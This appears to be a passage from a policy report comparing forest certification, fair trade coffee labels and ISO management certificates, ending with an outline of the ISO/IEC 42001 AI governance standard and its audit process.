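FSC's certificates covered 22 million hectares in 2001 and 171 million by the end of 2025, 7.4% more than a year earlier. PEFC (2025) reports a much larger area than FSC but far fewer chain-of-custody certificates.

| End of 2025 | FSC | PEFC |
|---|---|---|
| Certified forest | 171.4 million hectares | 296.0 million hectares |
| Share of the world's forest | 4.2% | 7.3% |
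| Area in the tropics | 13.5 million hectares (8%) | about 25 million hectares (8%) |
| Chain-of-custody certificates | 68,037 | 13,977 |

The shares are based on a world forest area of 4.06 billion hectares, the figure given in Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified*. PEFC does not list a tropical total, so the table adds up its figures for countries that lie mainly in the tropics. That total includes all of Brazil, although part of the country lies south of the tropics.

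North America has 54% of PEFC's certified area and Europe has 28%. SFI-certified forests in Canada and the United States cover 145 million hectares, almost half of PEFC's total. The British government's *Area of forestry land under certified sustainable management schemes* (2025) notes that many woodlands hold both FSC and PEFC certificates, so adding the two schemes' totals would count some forests twice.

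FSC's founders were responding largely to the destruction of tropical forests, but only about a twelfth of its certified area is tropical. Much of its early growth came in Sweden, Poland and the United States, where forest managers' practices were already fairly close to its standards. Auld adds that certification tends to attract large, integrated companies in countries that already enforce demanding rules. Compliance is cheapest for these companies, so uptake has been highest where certification required the least change.

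Chain-of-custody certificates are harder to compare because one certificate can cover several companies. PEFC's 13,977 certificates cover more than 33,000 companies. Still, FSC has almost five times as many certificates as PEFC, although it certifies a much smaller area of forest, which suggests that it has been especially successful with manufacturers and traders.

### What governments contributed

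Although FSC is a private body, governments did a lot to increase demand for its certificates, some of them as buyers. Britain, for example, requires central government departments to buy legal and sustainable timber, and accepts either FSC or PEFC certificates as evidence. This helps certification in general but also makes the two schemes more interchangeable.

Mexico's environment ministry and its forest agency lacked the staff and money to enforce forest law, and saw FSC as a way to make up for this. According to Blackman and colleagues, the two agencies offered economic and regulatory incentives for certification, mainly in the south. In the northern state of Durango, forest owners wanted certificates so they could sell to Europe. Neither the incentives nor the European market was enough to keep most owners in the scheme. At least 100 Mexican forests obtained a certificate after 1996,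 but only 48 had an active one by late 2014. FSC's rules evidently did not bind those owners as a law would have.

Laws against illegal timber gave importers another reason to ask where their wood came from. The United States extended the Lacey Act, an old wildlife law, to illegally logged timber in 2008, and the European Union's Timber Regulation took effect in 2013. A certificate can help an importer assess the risk that wood is illegal, but it does not exempt the importer from the law. The EU has since adopted a broader regulation on deforestation, then delayed and revised it. FSC says the delays and revisions created difficulties, but it has continued to adapt its tools to the new requirements.

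Governments also affect how certification works in practice. Bartley compared Indonesia, a democracy since the late 1990s, with authoritarian China. Few Indonesian forests were certified, despite the early start in Java, while certification grew quickly but shakily in China. He suggests that high standards may be easier to implement under more repressive governments, and rejects the idea that global supply chains can override local politics. If he is right, forests with the same certificate may differ greatly.

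### Does certification protect forests?

Owners of well-managed forests are more likely to seek certification, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests makes certification look more effective than it is. Blackman and colleagues reviewed the research in 2015 and found only six quantitative studies that tried to correct for this bias. Five of them found little or no environmental benefit.

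Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) is one of the most careful studies of certification's effect on deforestation. It uses difference-in-differences, which measures how much deforestation changed in certified forests and subtracts the change in similar uncertified forests over the same period. Differences between the two groups that stay constant, such as terrain or a manager's long-standing attitudes, cancel out.

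According to the 2015 version, the researchers used satellite images from 2001 to 2012 to measure clearing in 64 Mexican forests that held a certificate at some point and 2,946 that never did. They matched each certified forest with up to four others in the same region that were similar in size, altitude, distance from cities and other respects, which left 205 forests. They found that certification had no statistically significant effect on deforestation. The result was the same when they looked only at the first five years of certification, at the two years before certification, at northern and southern Mexico separately, and at forests where loggers select individual trees. Most estimates showed slightly more clearing in certified forests, but chance could easily explain the difference.

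Certification may still have had an effect. The forests in the study lost only about 0.1% of their area a year, so there was little clearing to prevent. The estimates are also imprecise. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that certification could have cut deforestation by a quarter without the study detecting it. The satellite data recorded clearing but not degradation, which is damage to a forest that remains standing.

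Auld cites evaluations which concluded that certification is better suited to reducing damage in working forests than to stopping deforestation. Farming often drives deforestation, and a landowner who wants to replace trees with crops has no use for a timber certificate. It may therefore be fairer to judge certification by its effect on forest degradation.

Daniela Miteva and colleagues found more encouraging results in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where they compared certified and uncertified logging concessions, also using matching and difference-in-differences. *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025) reports that certification reduced total deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Malnutrition, which Miteva's team used as a measure of welfare, also fell, but certified concessions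 had more perforation, meaning gaps inside the remaining forest.

The Mexican and Indonesian results may both be right. At the deforestation rate in the Mexican study, an average forest would lose about 1.3% of its area in twelve years, so certification could not have saved 5% of it. Certification may reduce deforestation only where a lot of forest would otherwise be cleared, and certification is least common in those places.

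Rana and Sills (2017), in *Does certification change the trajectory of tree cover in working forests*, studied ten certified forests in Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia. They compared each one with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of uncertified forests that had followed a similar path before certification. Doswald and colleagues summarise the results as some reductions in tree loss in Indonesia, no effect in Gabon and increases in tree loss in Brazil.

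Doswald and colleagues wrote their review for the evaluation unit of the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. They found only five studies of certification and forest cover that met their criteria, and one of those was about coffee. Of the four on FSC, one found a clear benefit, one found mixed effects and two found no significant effect. The studies measured outcomes too differently for the reviewers to combine them into one estimate. Four studies are very little evidence for any general conclusion after three decades of certification.

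Other researchers have compared whole countries. Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025), in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*, used data on more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019 and found no significant link between forest loss and the area under FSC or PEFC certificates. Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, in *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection*, found much the same for 2013 to 2023. But these comparisons are a weak test of what happens in certified forests, because certificates usually cover only part of a country's forest, and fires or farming elsewhere can hide a local benefit. The ANU Fenner School, in an account of the second study, accepts that certification can be effective at the scale of a single forest. Still, the national studies suggest that certification at its present scale will not stop deforestation.

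The evidence on wildlife is somewhat more favourable. Matias (2024), in *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity*, combined results from 57 studies and found more plant species in certified areas. The results for mammals depended on the species' ecological traits. But certified forests may have had more plant species to begin with, so certification may not explain the whole difference.

### The critics and FSC's reply

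Critics argue that FSC mostly rewards companies that were already doing well. Auditors' records give this claim some support. Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014), in *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?*, examined 1,162 corrective action requests from 35 Mexican forests. Most concerned minor procedural matters, and more dealt with social, economic and legal issues than with environmental ones. An earlier study of 129 forests in 21 countries found that most requests called for substantial changes on the ground, but the Rainforest Alliance, which certified forests for FSC, published it. Bartley also warns that the reforms auditors record may not last.

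He concludes that private rules for land and labour have mostly failed to produce meaningful sustainability or fairness, although they are more than empty ceremony.

FSC replies that certification does protect forests. It cites a study of 70 countries from 2000 to 2021, by Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko, which found that certification helped maintain or increase forest cover, most of all in lower-middle-income countries. This conflicts with the other national studies, possibly because Boubacar and Sissoko measured forest cover, which new planting can raise even while old forest disappears, whereas Dröge and colleagues measured loss. National data are no better for proving a benefit than for ruling one out. FSC is revising its principles so that researchers can measure outcomes in certified forests more easily.

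False claims are a separate problem. An auditor who visits a timber trader sees that trader's records but may not see those of its suppliers and customers, so a dishonest trader can sell more certified wood than it bought. FSC has responded with investigations that compare transactions along a supply chain, and is trying to keep Russian timber out of certified products. Wood Central reports that FSC's certified area shrank after certificates in Russia and Belarus were suspended in 2022, so FSC has been willing to give up some growth. In 2025, FSC launched a tool for tracing products from the forest to the shop. Members at the Panama assembly passed a motion that commits FSC only to evaluate whether every certificate holder should have to use a digital system that tracks volumes.

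## What does fair trade show about buyers and price?

Forest certification spread mainly through retailers under attack from campaigners, with little help from shoppers. Fair trade relies more on shoppers, because it asks people in rich countries to pay extra so that farmers in poor ones earn more. Experiments show that some shoppers do pay extra. But farmers have gained less than the label suggests, and big coffee companies have increasingly turned to programmes they run themselves.

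### The floor price and the premium

A church-based organisation in the Netherlands created the first fair trade label, Max Havelaar, in 1988, when coffee prices were low. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) describes how similar labels spread through Europe and North America and joined under an umbrella body in 1997. That body, now called Fairtrade International, sets the standards, and a separate company, FLO-CERT, inspects producers. Exporters and importers need certificates too. Coffee growers generally have to run small family farms and belong to a democratic cooperative.

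Fair trade has rules on child labour, discrimination and pesticides, but its main purpose is to raise incomes. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015) point out in *Fair Trade and Free Entry* that this sets it apart from most other labels. An organic farmer needs a higher price just to cover the extra cost of organic farming, whereas a fair trade farmer should end up with more profit.

Anyone who buys coffee as fair trade must pay at least

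price = max(floor, market price) + premium

The floor is a minimum price meant to cover the average cost of sustainable production. The premium comes on top, and the cooperative's members decide together how to spend it, for example on a school, a clinic or better farming methods.

In 2011, Fairtrade set the floor for the main type of coffee at $1.40 a pound and the premium at 20 cents. If the market price is $1.00, the buyer pays the floor plus the premium, or $1.60, which is 60 cents more than for ordinary coffee. If the market price rises to $2.00, the buyer pays $2.20, and the cooperative gains only the premium. According to Luna and Trottier-Michaud (2026), in *Coffee and Sustainability*, coffee prices hovered above $2 from April 2024 and passed $4 in March 2025. A floor of $1.40 would have made no difference then.

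A certificate lets a cooperative offer its coffee on fair trade terms, but no buyer has to accept. Coffee without a fair trade buyer sells at the market price.

### Do shoppers pay?

In surveys, most people say they would pay more for ethical goods. Hertel, Scruggs and Heidkamp found that over 75% of the American coffee buyers they surveyed in 2006 said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for fair trade. People may exaggerate their generosity to an interviewer, so Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested what shoppers actually did in 26 stores of an American supermarket chain.

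The stores sold coffee beans from self-service bins, and two of the coffees were fair trade. The researchers put a fair trade label on those bins in half the stores. In the other half, they used a label of the same size and colour that only named the brand. After four weeks the stores swapped labels. Prices stayed the same throughout.

In a separate test, both coffees carried a fair trade label in every store. Half the stores charged a dollar a pound more and used a label that linked the higher price to fair trade. The two groups of stores also swapped conditions after four weeks.

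| Coffee | Usual price per pound | Change in sales from the label, at the usual price | Change in sales from a $1 increase, with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Roast | $11.99 | +8% | +2% |
| Coffee Blend | $10.99 | +13% | −30% |

At the usual price, the label raised combined sales of the two coffees by about 10%. When the price went up, many buyers of the cheaper blend stopped buying it, and some apparently switched to the only other coffee that still cost $10.99.

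Buyers of French Roast mostly stayed. The 2% rise in sales is well within the margin of error, and the data are also compatible with a fall of about 13%. But past sales suggest that an unlabelled coffee in these stores would lose about a third of its sales after an 8% price increase, so the label probably did keep customers. That estimate comes from temporary price cuts, and shoppers may respond differently to increases.

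An earlier experiment by Hiscox in a New York store had more striking results. Sales of goods with a label about fair labour standards rose by 16% to 33% even when the store raised their prices by 10% to 20%. But Hainmueller and colleagues, who include Hiscox, accept that such early tests could not separate the effect of a label from other differences between products or from changes over time. Their own experiment is more reliable, but it covered only one chain in New England, and each test lasted eight weeks.

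Some shoppers will evidently pay for a quality they cannot verify. They were the larger group in these stores, since French Roast outsold the blend by nearly two to one. But their money does not automatically reach farmers. The extra dollar was ten times the 10 cents a pound that cooperatives received as a premium at the time. Outside the experiment, the chain charged no more for its fair trade coffees than for similar uncertified ones. Fair trade also still had only a little over 3% of the American retail coffee market.

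### How much reaches farmers?

For each pound of coffee that a cooperative certifies, its average gain is

gain = s × (premium + max(0, floor − market price)) − c

where s is the share of its coffee that it manages to sell as fair trade and c is the cost of certification per pound. Suppose s is 20% and c is 3 cents. With the market price at $1.00 and the 2011 rates, the cooperative gains 0.2 × 60 − 3 = 9 cents a pound. At $2.00, it gains 0.2 × 20 − 3 = 1 cent.

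According to de Janvry and colleagues, even these gains should not last. Any cooperative that meets the standards can join, and nobody limits the total amount of certified coffee. Certifiers earn a fee for each certification, so they have little reason to turn applicants away. As more cooperatives join, each sells a smaller share of its coffee as fair trade, until the expected gain falls to zero. In the example, if that share (s) falls from 20% to 15%, the gain disappears at a market price of $2.00.

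The researchers tested this argument on the records of an association of about 100 Central American cooperatives from 1997 to 2009. They could compare prices for the same beans because the association often sold part of a delivery as fair trade and the rest as ordinary coffee. In 2001, when coffee prices had collapsed, fair trade buyers paid roughly double the market price, about 60 cents a pound more. But the association never sold more than 28% of its certified coffee as fair trade, and at the worst point of the slump it sold only 13%.

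Fair trade raised the association's price by an average of 4.4 cents a pound across all the coffee it certified. After certification costs, which producers have paid since 2004, the average gain was 2.5 cents, but over the last five years it was a loss of 1.2 cents. A typical grower gained an average of $20 to $53 a year, depending on how much the cooperative passed on. The price floor also did little to stabilise income, because the association's average price varied almost as much as it would have without fair trade.

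New entrants aren't the only possible reason the share sold as fair trade fell during the slump. Importers may simply buy less fair trade coffee when it costs twice as much as ordinary coffee. In either case, cooperatives had the fewest fair trade buyers when they needed them most.

The same records show that buyers paid almost exactly the price the rules required. This had little effect on incomes because the price rule covered only the coffee that buyers chose to purchase as fair trade, so a stricter audit would not have helped.

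Dragusanu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Costa Rica, using data on 329 coffee mills from 1999 to 2014. They compared each mill with itself over time and checked whether certified mills did better in years when the price floor was further above the market price. This deals with much of the problem that certified mills may differ from others, since most such differences would not rise and fall with the world coffee price. Certified mills earned more when the floor applied. But each extra cent that fair trade buyers had to pay raised a certified mill's average price by only 0.11 cents, which implies that the mills sold about 11% of their eligible coffee as fair trade.

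The researchers then used household surveys to see who gained. They estimated the effect of moving from no certified exports in a district to the average level:

- Farm owners, about a third of people in the coffee sector, earned 2.2% more.
- Pickers and other unskilled workers, who made up 61% of the sector and were its poorest group, gained nothing measurable.
- Traders, hauliers and other intermediaries, the remaining 6%, earned 2.6% less.

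Intermediaries had earned about 40% more than farm owners, and fair trade narrowed that gap. Cooperatives often spent their premiums on schools and scholarships, but the study found no increase in school enrolment. It measured only short-run effects, so it would miss benefits that build up slowly, such as better access to credit or a lasting relationship with a buyer. Certification also made mills less likely to close.

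Forest certification mostly attracted landowners who were already close to the standard. In Costa Rica, by contrast, cooperatives told researchers that fair trade was often a last resort for producers who had trouble selling their coffee. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified farms could therefore make fair trade look worse than it is.

### Breakaway labels and company programmes

Fair Trade USA, which certified fair trade goods for the American market, left the international system at the end of 2011. It kept the same price rules and said it wanted to extend fair trade's benefits to millions more farmers and workers. For coffee, the international system generally admitted only small family farms, so a label meant for hired workers would have to admit larger farms.

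Leaving did not necessarily weaken Fair Trade USA's standards. Dietz, Grabs and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of VSS on Sustainable Coffee Production in Latin America*, rated its written standards among the three strongest for coffee. The greater danger was probably oversupply. Cooperatives already had far more certified coffee than they could sell as fair trade, and new farms would add to the surplus unless the new label also attracted new buyers.

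Companies have also created their own labels and programmes. The supermarket chain Whole Foods introduced a "Whole Trade" label, Starbucks runs C.A.F.E. Practices, and Nestlé's Nespresso runs the AAA programme. Luna and Trottier-Michaud class the coffee companies' programmes as second-party assurance, with no accreditation body overseeing the people who check the farms.

Ten large roasters bought about 3.4 million tonnes of coffee in 2024, and roughly 63% of it met a standard for responsible sourcing, either an independent one or a company's own, up from 39% in 2020. Starbucks reported almost 100% and Nestlé 89%, but Lavazza reported 11%, and Melitta's share fell from nearly 25% to 9%. The companies report these figures themselves and define responsible sourcing differently, so the increase partly reflects the spread of their own programmes.

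Club theory predicts that buyers will trust a company's own promise less than an outside label. Relying on their own programmes does not seem to have hurt the roasters much, perhaps because shoppers do not notice the difference. Luna and Trottier-Michaud attribute the rise in sustainable sourcing mainly to regulation. From 30 December 2026, the European Union is due to require large companies to trace coffee to land that has not been recently deforested.

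Fairtrade has meanwhile shrunk in coffee:

| Scheme | Certified coffee in 2023 | Average change per year, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4C | 1.83 million tonnes | +3.3% |
| Rainforest Alliance | 1.78 million tonnes | +0.4% |
| Fairtrade | 0.58 million tonnes | −8.5% |
| Organic | 0.53 million tonnes | +9.2% |

At that rate, Fairtrade lost about 30% of its certified volume in four years. Company programmes may have contributed, as may the sharp rise in coffee prices, which made a guaranteed minimum price less valuable. Some coffee has more than one certificate, so the total share of world production certified under all schemes is uncertain, between 24% and 42%. Only about 51% of certified coffee was sold as certified in 2023, which suggests that oversupply is common in other schemes too.

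### Do strict schemes stay small?

The largest scheme in the table, 4C, is also one of the least demanding. Dietz and Auffenberg (2014), in *The Efficacy of Private Voluntary Certification Schemes*, found that this was typical. They selected important coffee schemes and used an index to score how strict their standards and enforcement were. They then compared these scores with market shares using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for patterns in how a limited number of cases combine different features. The schemes with larger market shares had loose standards, ineffective enforcement or both, and those that were strict in both respects had insignificant shares.

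They attribute this to cost. Stricter rules and inspections make coffee more expensive to produce, and schemes can pass only some of that cost on to buyers. This gives schemes that are trying to grow an incentive to make compliance cheaper. The supermarket experiment fits this explanation, since sales of the cheaper blend fell by almost a third when its price rose by only 9%.

The finding covers a few schemes in one industry at one point in time, so it can't show that any of them loosened its rules to grow. Some may have been lax from the start. Researchers also know little about most other schemes. *Missing the Bigger Picture* (2019) notes that studies of private standards in developing countries have concentrated on a small set of well-known programmes.

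A scheme can also weaken in practice as it grows, even if its rules stay the same. Dietz and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 small coffee farmers in Honduras, Colombia and Costa Rica, and compared certified farmers with similar uncertified ones on 38 measures, such as income, child labour and erosion. Across all the schemes, 63% of the comparisons showed no significant difference, about a quarter favoured the certified farmers and 10% favoured the uncertified ones.

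The UTZ scheme had some of the strictest written rules, but 76% of its comparisons showed no difference. The researchers attribute this to the "mainstreaming paradox": as a scheme grows, it takes in farmers who need more training and equipment, but it tends to spend less on each one. In Honduras, the average UTZ group had 800 producers. An index of written rules would not show this large-scale decoupling.

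Rainforest Alliance is a partial exception to the trade-off. Its written rules were strict, yet it certified almost as much coffee as 4C in 2023 and did better than the comparison group on 55% of measures in the survey. But it performed worst on environmental measures, and it is large partly because it merged with UTZ in 2018.

Nespresso's and Starbucks's programmes mostly made no measurable difference. The survey was a hard test for them because their farmers usually had Fairtrade certificates already, so it measured only what the company programmes added. Independence from a single buyer did not guarantee results either, since 80% of comparisons for 4C, which no single buyer owns, showed no difference.

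The best evidence against a simple trade-off comes from Bemelmans, Depoorter and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary sustainability standards and trading-up in tropical agrifood commodities*. They studied ten standards for seven crops, including coffee, cocoa and bananas, using exports from 83 countries and data on certified land from 2012 to 2020. Exports generally grew as certification spread, and they grew just as much under standards that were stricter overall. When the certified share of a country's cropland rose by ten percentage points, export prices fell by 1.4% under a standard of average strictness but rose by 1.2% under a much stricter one.

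Procedures had a different effect. Exports grew less under standards that made more use of minimum prices, premiums and training to secure compliance, while stricter audits and sanctions were associated with better prices. The study cannot fully rule out other causes. It measures countries' total exports rather than each scheme's sales, so it does not directly contradict Dietz and Auffenberg's finding about market shares. But it weakens their explanation, because buyers appear to pay for at least some of the extra strictness.

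Under most of the standards, however, prices fell as certification spread. Bemelmans and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including lower costs and oversupply. Another is that large processors and retailers start to require a certificate from every supplier and stop paying extra for it. Growers would then have to follow the rules to keep those buyers, even if shoppers paid no more.

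## Why did ISO management certificates spread so widely?

Organisations hold more than two million ISO management certificates, although hardly any shoppers look for them. Much of the demand came from large companies and governments that wanted assurance about their suppliers. The certificates cover management procedures, so what the holder has promised to do is less obvious than with a timber or coffee certificate. Researchers have found some benefits, but also many organisations that changed little after obtaining a certificate. The AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same model.

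### What the standards require

ISO 9001 covers quality management, and ISO 14001 covers environmental management. Researchers often write "ISO 9000" for the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001. To obtain a quality certificate, an organisation documents how it does the work that affects quality. An auditor then checks whether the procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them. In the 1990s the requirements covered contracts, design, purchasing, production and inspection (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002, *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*).

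To earn ISO 14001 certification, a facility first conducts a full review of its environmental practices. Its managers then adopt a plan, assign responsibilities and set out how they will correct problems. Potoski and Prakash point out in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that the facility must commit to obeying environmental law, but can stay certified without showing that its record has improved.

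Neither standard limits defects or emissions. Castka and Corbett's *Management Systems Standards* (2013), a review of more than 200 studies, explains that a standard meant for both steel mills and sandwich shops has to be generic. The idea is that good procedures usually produce good results if people follow them. Still, a company could in principle make a mediocre product consistently and keep its certificate.

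ISO has no part in the audits. An applicant chooses and pays its own certifier, which may be a small local firm or a global one, and often hires a consultant to help it prepare. Accreditation bodies observe some audits, but no single organisation is responsible for making sure auditors everywhere apply a standard the same way.

Certification took from nine months to more than two years in the 1990s and cost the average firm about $187,000. The certificate typically lasted three years, with regular audits during that time.

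### How many certificates are there?

ISO's survey for 2024 counted 1,474,118 ISO 9001 certificates, covering 2.3 million sites, and 676,232 ISO 14001 certificates, covering 1.2 million, according to Global STD. By comparison, FSC has about 68,000 chain-of-custody certificates. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) announced a newer edition, with data up to the end of 2025.

The growth in certificates is hard to measure because ISO's totals fluctuate with how many accredited certifiers report and what they include (ISO, 2017). The survey for 2023 counted only 837,978 ISO 9001 certificates, so the total apparently rose by 76% the next year, probably mostly because of better reporting. From 2016 to 2024, ISO 9001 certificates increased by a third and ISO 14001 certificates almost doubled, although changes in reporting may have affected these figures too.

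### Governments and large buyers

Before ISO 9000, large manufacturers such as Ford and Toyota had begun to inspect their suppliers' production processes instead of just checking the parts that arrived. Castka and Corbett describe how suppliers then faced repeated audits and had to keep separate documents for each customer. Suppliers could expect a single standard, audited by an outsider, to reduce this work, so they could gain from certification even if it attracted no new customers.

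Governments also helped ISO certificates spread. The British Standards Institution published a forerunner of ISO 9000 in 1979, and about 6,000 British certificates existed when the first ISO 9000 certificates appeared in 1987. As the European Community prepared its single market, it made ISO 9000 part of its system for checking products, and some of its directives required firms to register their quality systems. In the mid-1990s, American agencies including the Defense Department and NASA decided to accept ISO certification from their suppliers.

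Private buyers also demanded certificates early on. In a 1991 survey of five European countries, more than half of large firms required supplies to come from certified companies. Britain held 60% of the world's 46,571 certificates in September 1993, but 22% of the 271,847 in December 1998.

Guler and colleagues used data on 85 countries from 1993 to 1998 to test whether countries gained more certificates after increases in government spending, foreign investment or certification among their trading partners. They compared each country with itself over time, so constant differences between countries cannot explain the results.

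To measure the influence of trading partners, they added up, for all partners,

certificates in the partner country × (partner's share of trade)²

Squaring the trade share gives close trading partners much more weight. A certificate in a country that accounts for half of another's trade counts four times as much as one in a country that accounts for a quarter.

The table converts their main estimates into the approximate effect of a 10% rise in each factor.

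| Factor | Change in a country's certificates |
|---|---|
| Certification among close trading partners | +7% |
| Government consumption as a share of GDP | +4.5% |
| Stock of foreign investment as a share of GDP | +3.6% |
| Certification in countries that trade similar products | +1.4% |
| Technical publications per person | No significant effect |

The results for close trading partners and foreign investment are the most reliable. The other two positive results were no longer significant under a simpler statistical method, though the researchers consider that method less suitable for counts of certificates. Government consumption is a crude measure of what the state buys from companies, since it includes spending on schools and health care.

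Technical knowledge made no clear difference to the spread of the certificates, even though the standard is technical. Guler and colleagues suggest that decoupling could be one reason, because a firm that wants only the certificate needs less expertise than one that wants to change how it works. They accept that they measured the spread of certificates and not of better practices. Their data also begin six years after the first certificates, so they can't show what started the spread.

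In *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (2006), Charles Corbett used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to examine whether particular customers put pressure on their suppliers to get certified, which national totals cannot show. The usual explanation was that European firms obtained certificates first and then required them from suppliers, including those abroad, and that other local firms adopted the standard after exporters brought it into a country. Corbett's results were consistent with the standard having spread partly in this way.

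Export markets seem to have mattered for ISO 14001 too. *Racing to the Bottom* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) covered 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged adoption in countries whose major export markets had already adopted the standard. Demanding customers abroad could therefore push exporters towards stricter environmental management, although critics of globalisation had feared that trade would lower environmental standards. A certificate does not, however, prove that a factory pollutes less.

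A certificate can also become more useful as it spreads. In *Diffusion of ISO 9000 Standards*, Grajek (2004) found that certification increased exports between countries, and that certified firms tended to trade with each other more than with uncertified ones. He interprets the standard as a "common language" for business. In the signalling model, by contrast, a certificate no longer distinguishes firms once they all hold it. Even then, a firm may still need the certificate because it would lose customers without it.

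ISO certificates are a fairer test of Cashore's supply-chain theory than forestry is, and the theory explains much of their spread. But governments were among the most important early buyers, and European law added to the demand, so states were much more involved than the phrase "non-state market-driven" suggests.

Bartley's theory fits ISO 9001 less well, because that standard spread without boycotts or campaigns against well-known brands. A private standard therefore does not need a public conflict to gain authority. The theory fits ISO 14001 better. Castka and Corbett trace that standard to trade talks in which people worried that companies would move polluting factories to countries with lax laws. Negotiators thought it impossible for governments to agree on common environmental rules, and ISO offered a private alternative.

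### Do certified organisations perform better?

Castka and Corbett's answer is a "heavily qualified" yes, with stronger evidence for ISO 9000 than for ISO 14000.

Ann Terlaak and Andrew King (2006) followed American manufacturing facilities over eleven years and found that they grew faster after ISO 9000 certification. Improvements in their operations did not explain the growth, and the effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. This is what the signalling model predicts. It also means a certificate can be profitable for its holder even if the holder's products don't improve.

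David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Some of the difference may have arisen because better-run companies were more likely to seek certification, since matching can only adjust for characteristics researchers can observe.

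The most relevant question about ISO 14001 is whether it changes environmental conduct. Potoski and Prakash studied compliance at 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of the rules. They adjusted for its earlier record, its inspections and other factors, including unmeasured differences between certified and uncertified facilities.

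They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach by about 25 days a year. Before statistical adjustments, the gap was only about four days a year, with certified facilities in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit comes from the adjustments, which imply that the certified facilities would have done considerably worse than average without certification. That is possible, because ISO 14001 appealed most to firms with middling records, but nobody can directly check the assumptions about unmeasured differences. Simpler methods also linked certification with better compliance, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

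Potoski and Prakash suggest that the standard might help because a management system could reveal violations a facility had not noticed, and outside audits could deter managers from deliberately cutting corners. They did not test either explanation. They do not claim that the standard would work as well without strong environmental laws, since many of the violations it helps a firm avoid exist only because of those laws.

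*Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. A study that finds no benefit in one country may therefore be compatible with a study that finds a benefit in another.

More recently, EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) reported preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada that associated a 1% increase in ISO 14001 certificates with 0.14% lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. The data cover more than two decades, but an association between national totals is weak evidence that certification reduces emissions. Countries that clean up their energy supply may also have more companies seeking environmental certificates. EVS and the Canadian council are both standards organisations, so they have an interest in favourable findings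 about standards.

### Certificates without change

Some certified organisations implement a standard better than others. Olivier Boiral, a management researcher, interviewed people in certified Canadian organisations and described firms that treated ISO standards largely as a ceremony. Staff updated the paperwork shortly before an audit and then returned to their usual routines. Such interviews can show how a firm's daily work comes to differ from its certified procedures, but not how common this is.

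Comparisons between facilities suggest that poor implementation is common enough to matter. Overall, facilities certified to ISO 14001 did not differ significantly in environmental performance from uncertified ones, and only those that implemented the standard well outperformed uncertified ones. Yin and Schmeidler (2009) argue that uneven implementation may explain why studies of ISO 14001 disagree. A sample with many careful adopters will make the standard look effective. Buyers cannot rely on the certificate alone to find the better performers.

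Customers have some influence over how far a certified supplier complies with a standard. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) found that certified firms in China chose their level of compliance. Their choices depended on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from customers, and their own capabilities. If a buyer only asks to see the certificate, the supplier has little reason to do more than pass the audit. Buyers may therefore still need to do their own checks, even though ISO 9000 was supposed to replace many of them.

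Supply-chain pressure is better at getting companies certified than at getting them to follow the certified procedures. In markets where a supplier cannot sell without a certificate, the requirement to hold one has real authority, but the procedures that the certificate is supposed to guarantee may have much less.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of AI companies

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same model to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) lists transparency, bias, human oversight and risk among the areas it covers. IAS, an advertising technology company that holds a certificate, adds data quality, human rights and environmental impact. The main requirements are in seven clauses:

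- **Clause 4, context:** decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers, and identify who has an interest in them.
- **Clause 5, leadership:** adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- **Clause 6, planning:** set objectives, assess the risks, decide how to deal with them, and plan how to assess the effects of AI systems on people and society.
- **Clause 7, support:** provide the necessary resources, skills and documents.
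- **Clause 8, operation:** carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when something important changes.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation:** monitor results, run internal audits and have senior managers review the system.
- **Clause 10, improvement:** correct failures and deal with their causes.

An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as the data used to build a system, the records kept during development and the information given to users. A company chooses which controls to apply, records its choices and justifies leaving out the rest.

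ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to adopt than an entirely new kind of scheme because its clauses follow the same outline as those in ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and the information security standard ISO 27001. A company that already holds one of these certificates can reuse much of its paperwork and combine the audits. Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, obtained its ISO 42001 and ISO 27001 certificates through a single combined audit.

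The audit for a first certificate has two stages. The auditor first reviews documents and checks whether the company is ready, then interviews staff and checks a sample of records to see whether employees follow the procedures. At Hollin, the hypothetical seller of hiring software, an auditor might read Hollin's assessment of how its software could harm applicants, ask for the test results from a recent release and find out who approved the release. If Hollin's procedure required a test and nobody had run it, the auditor should record a failure.

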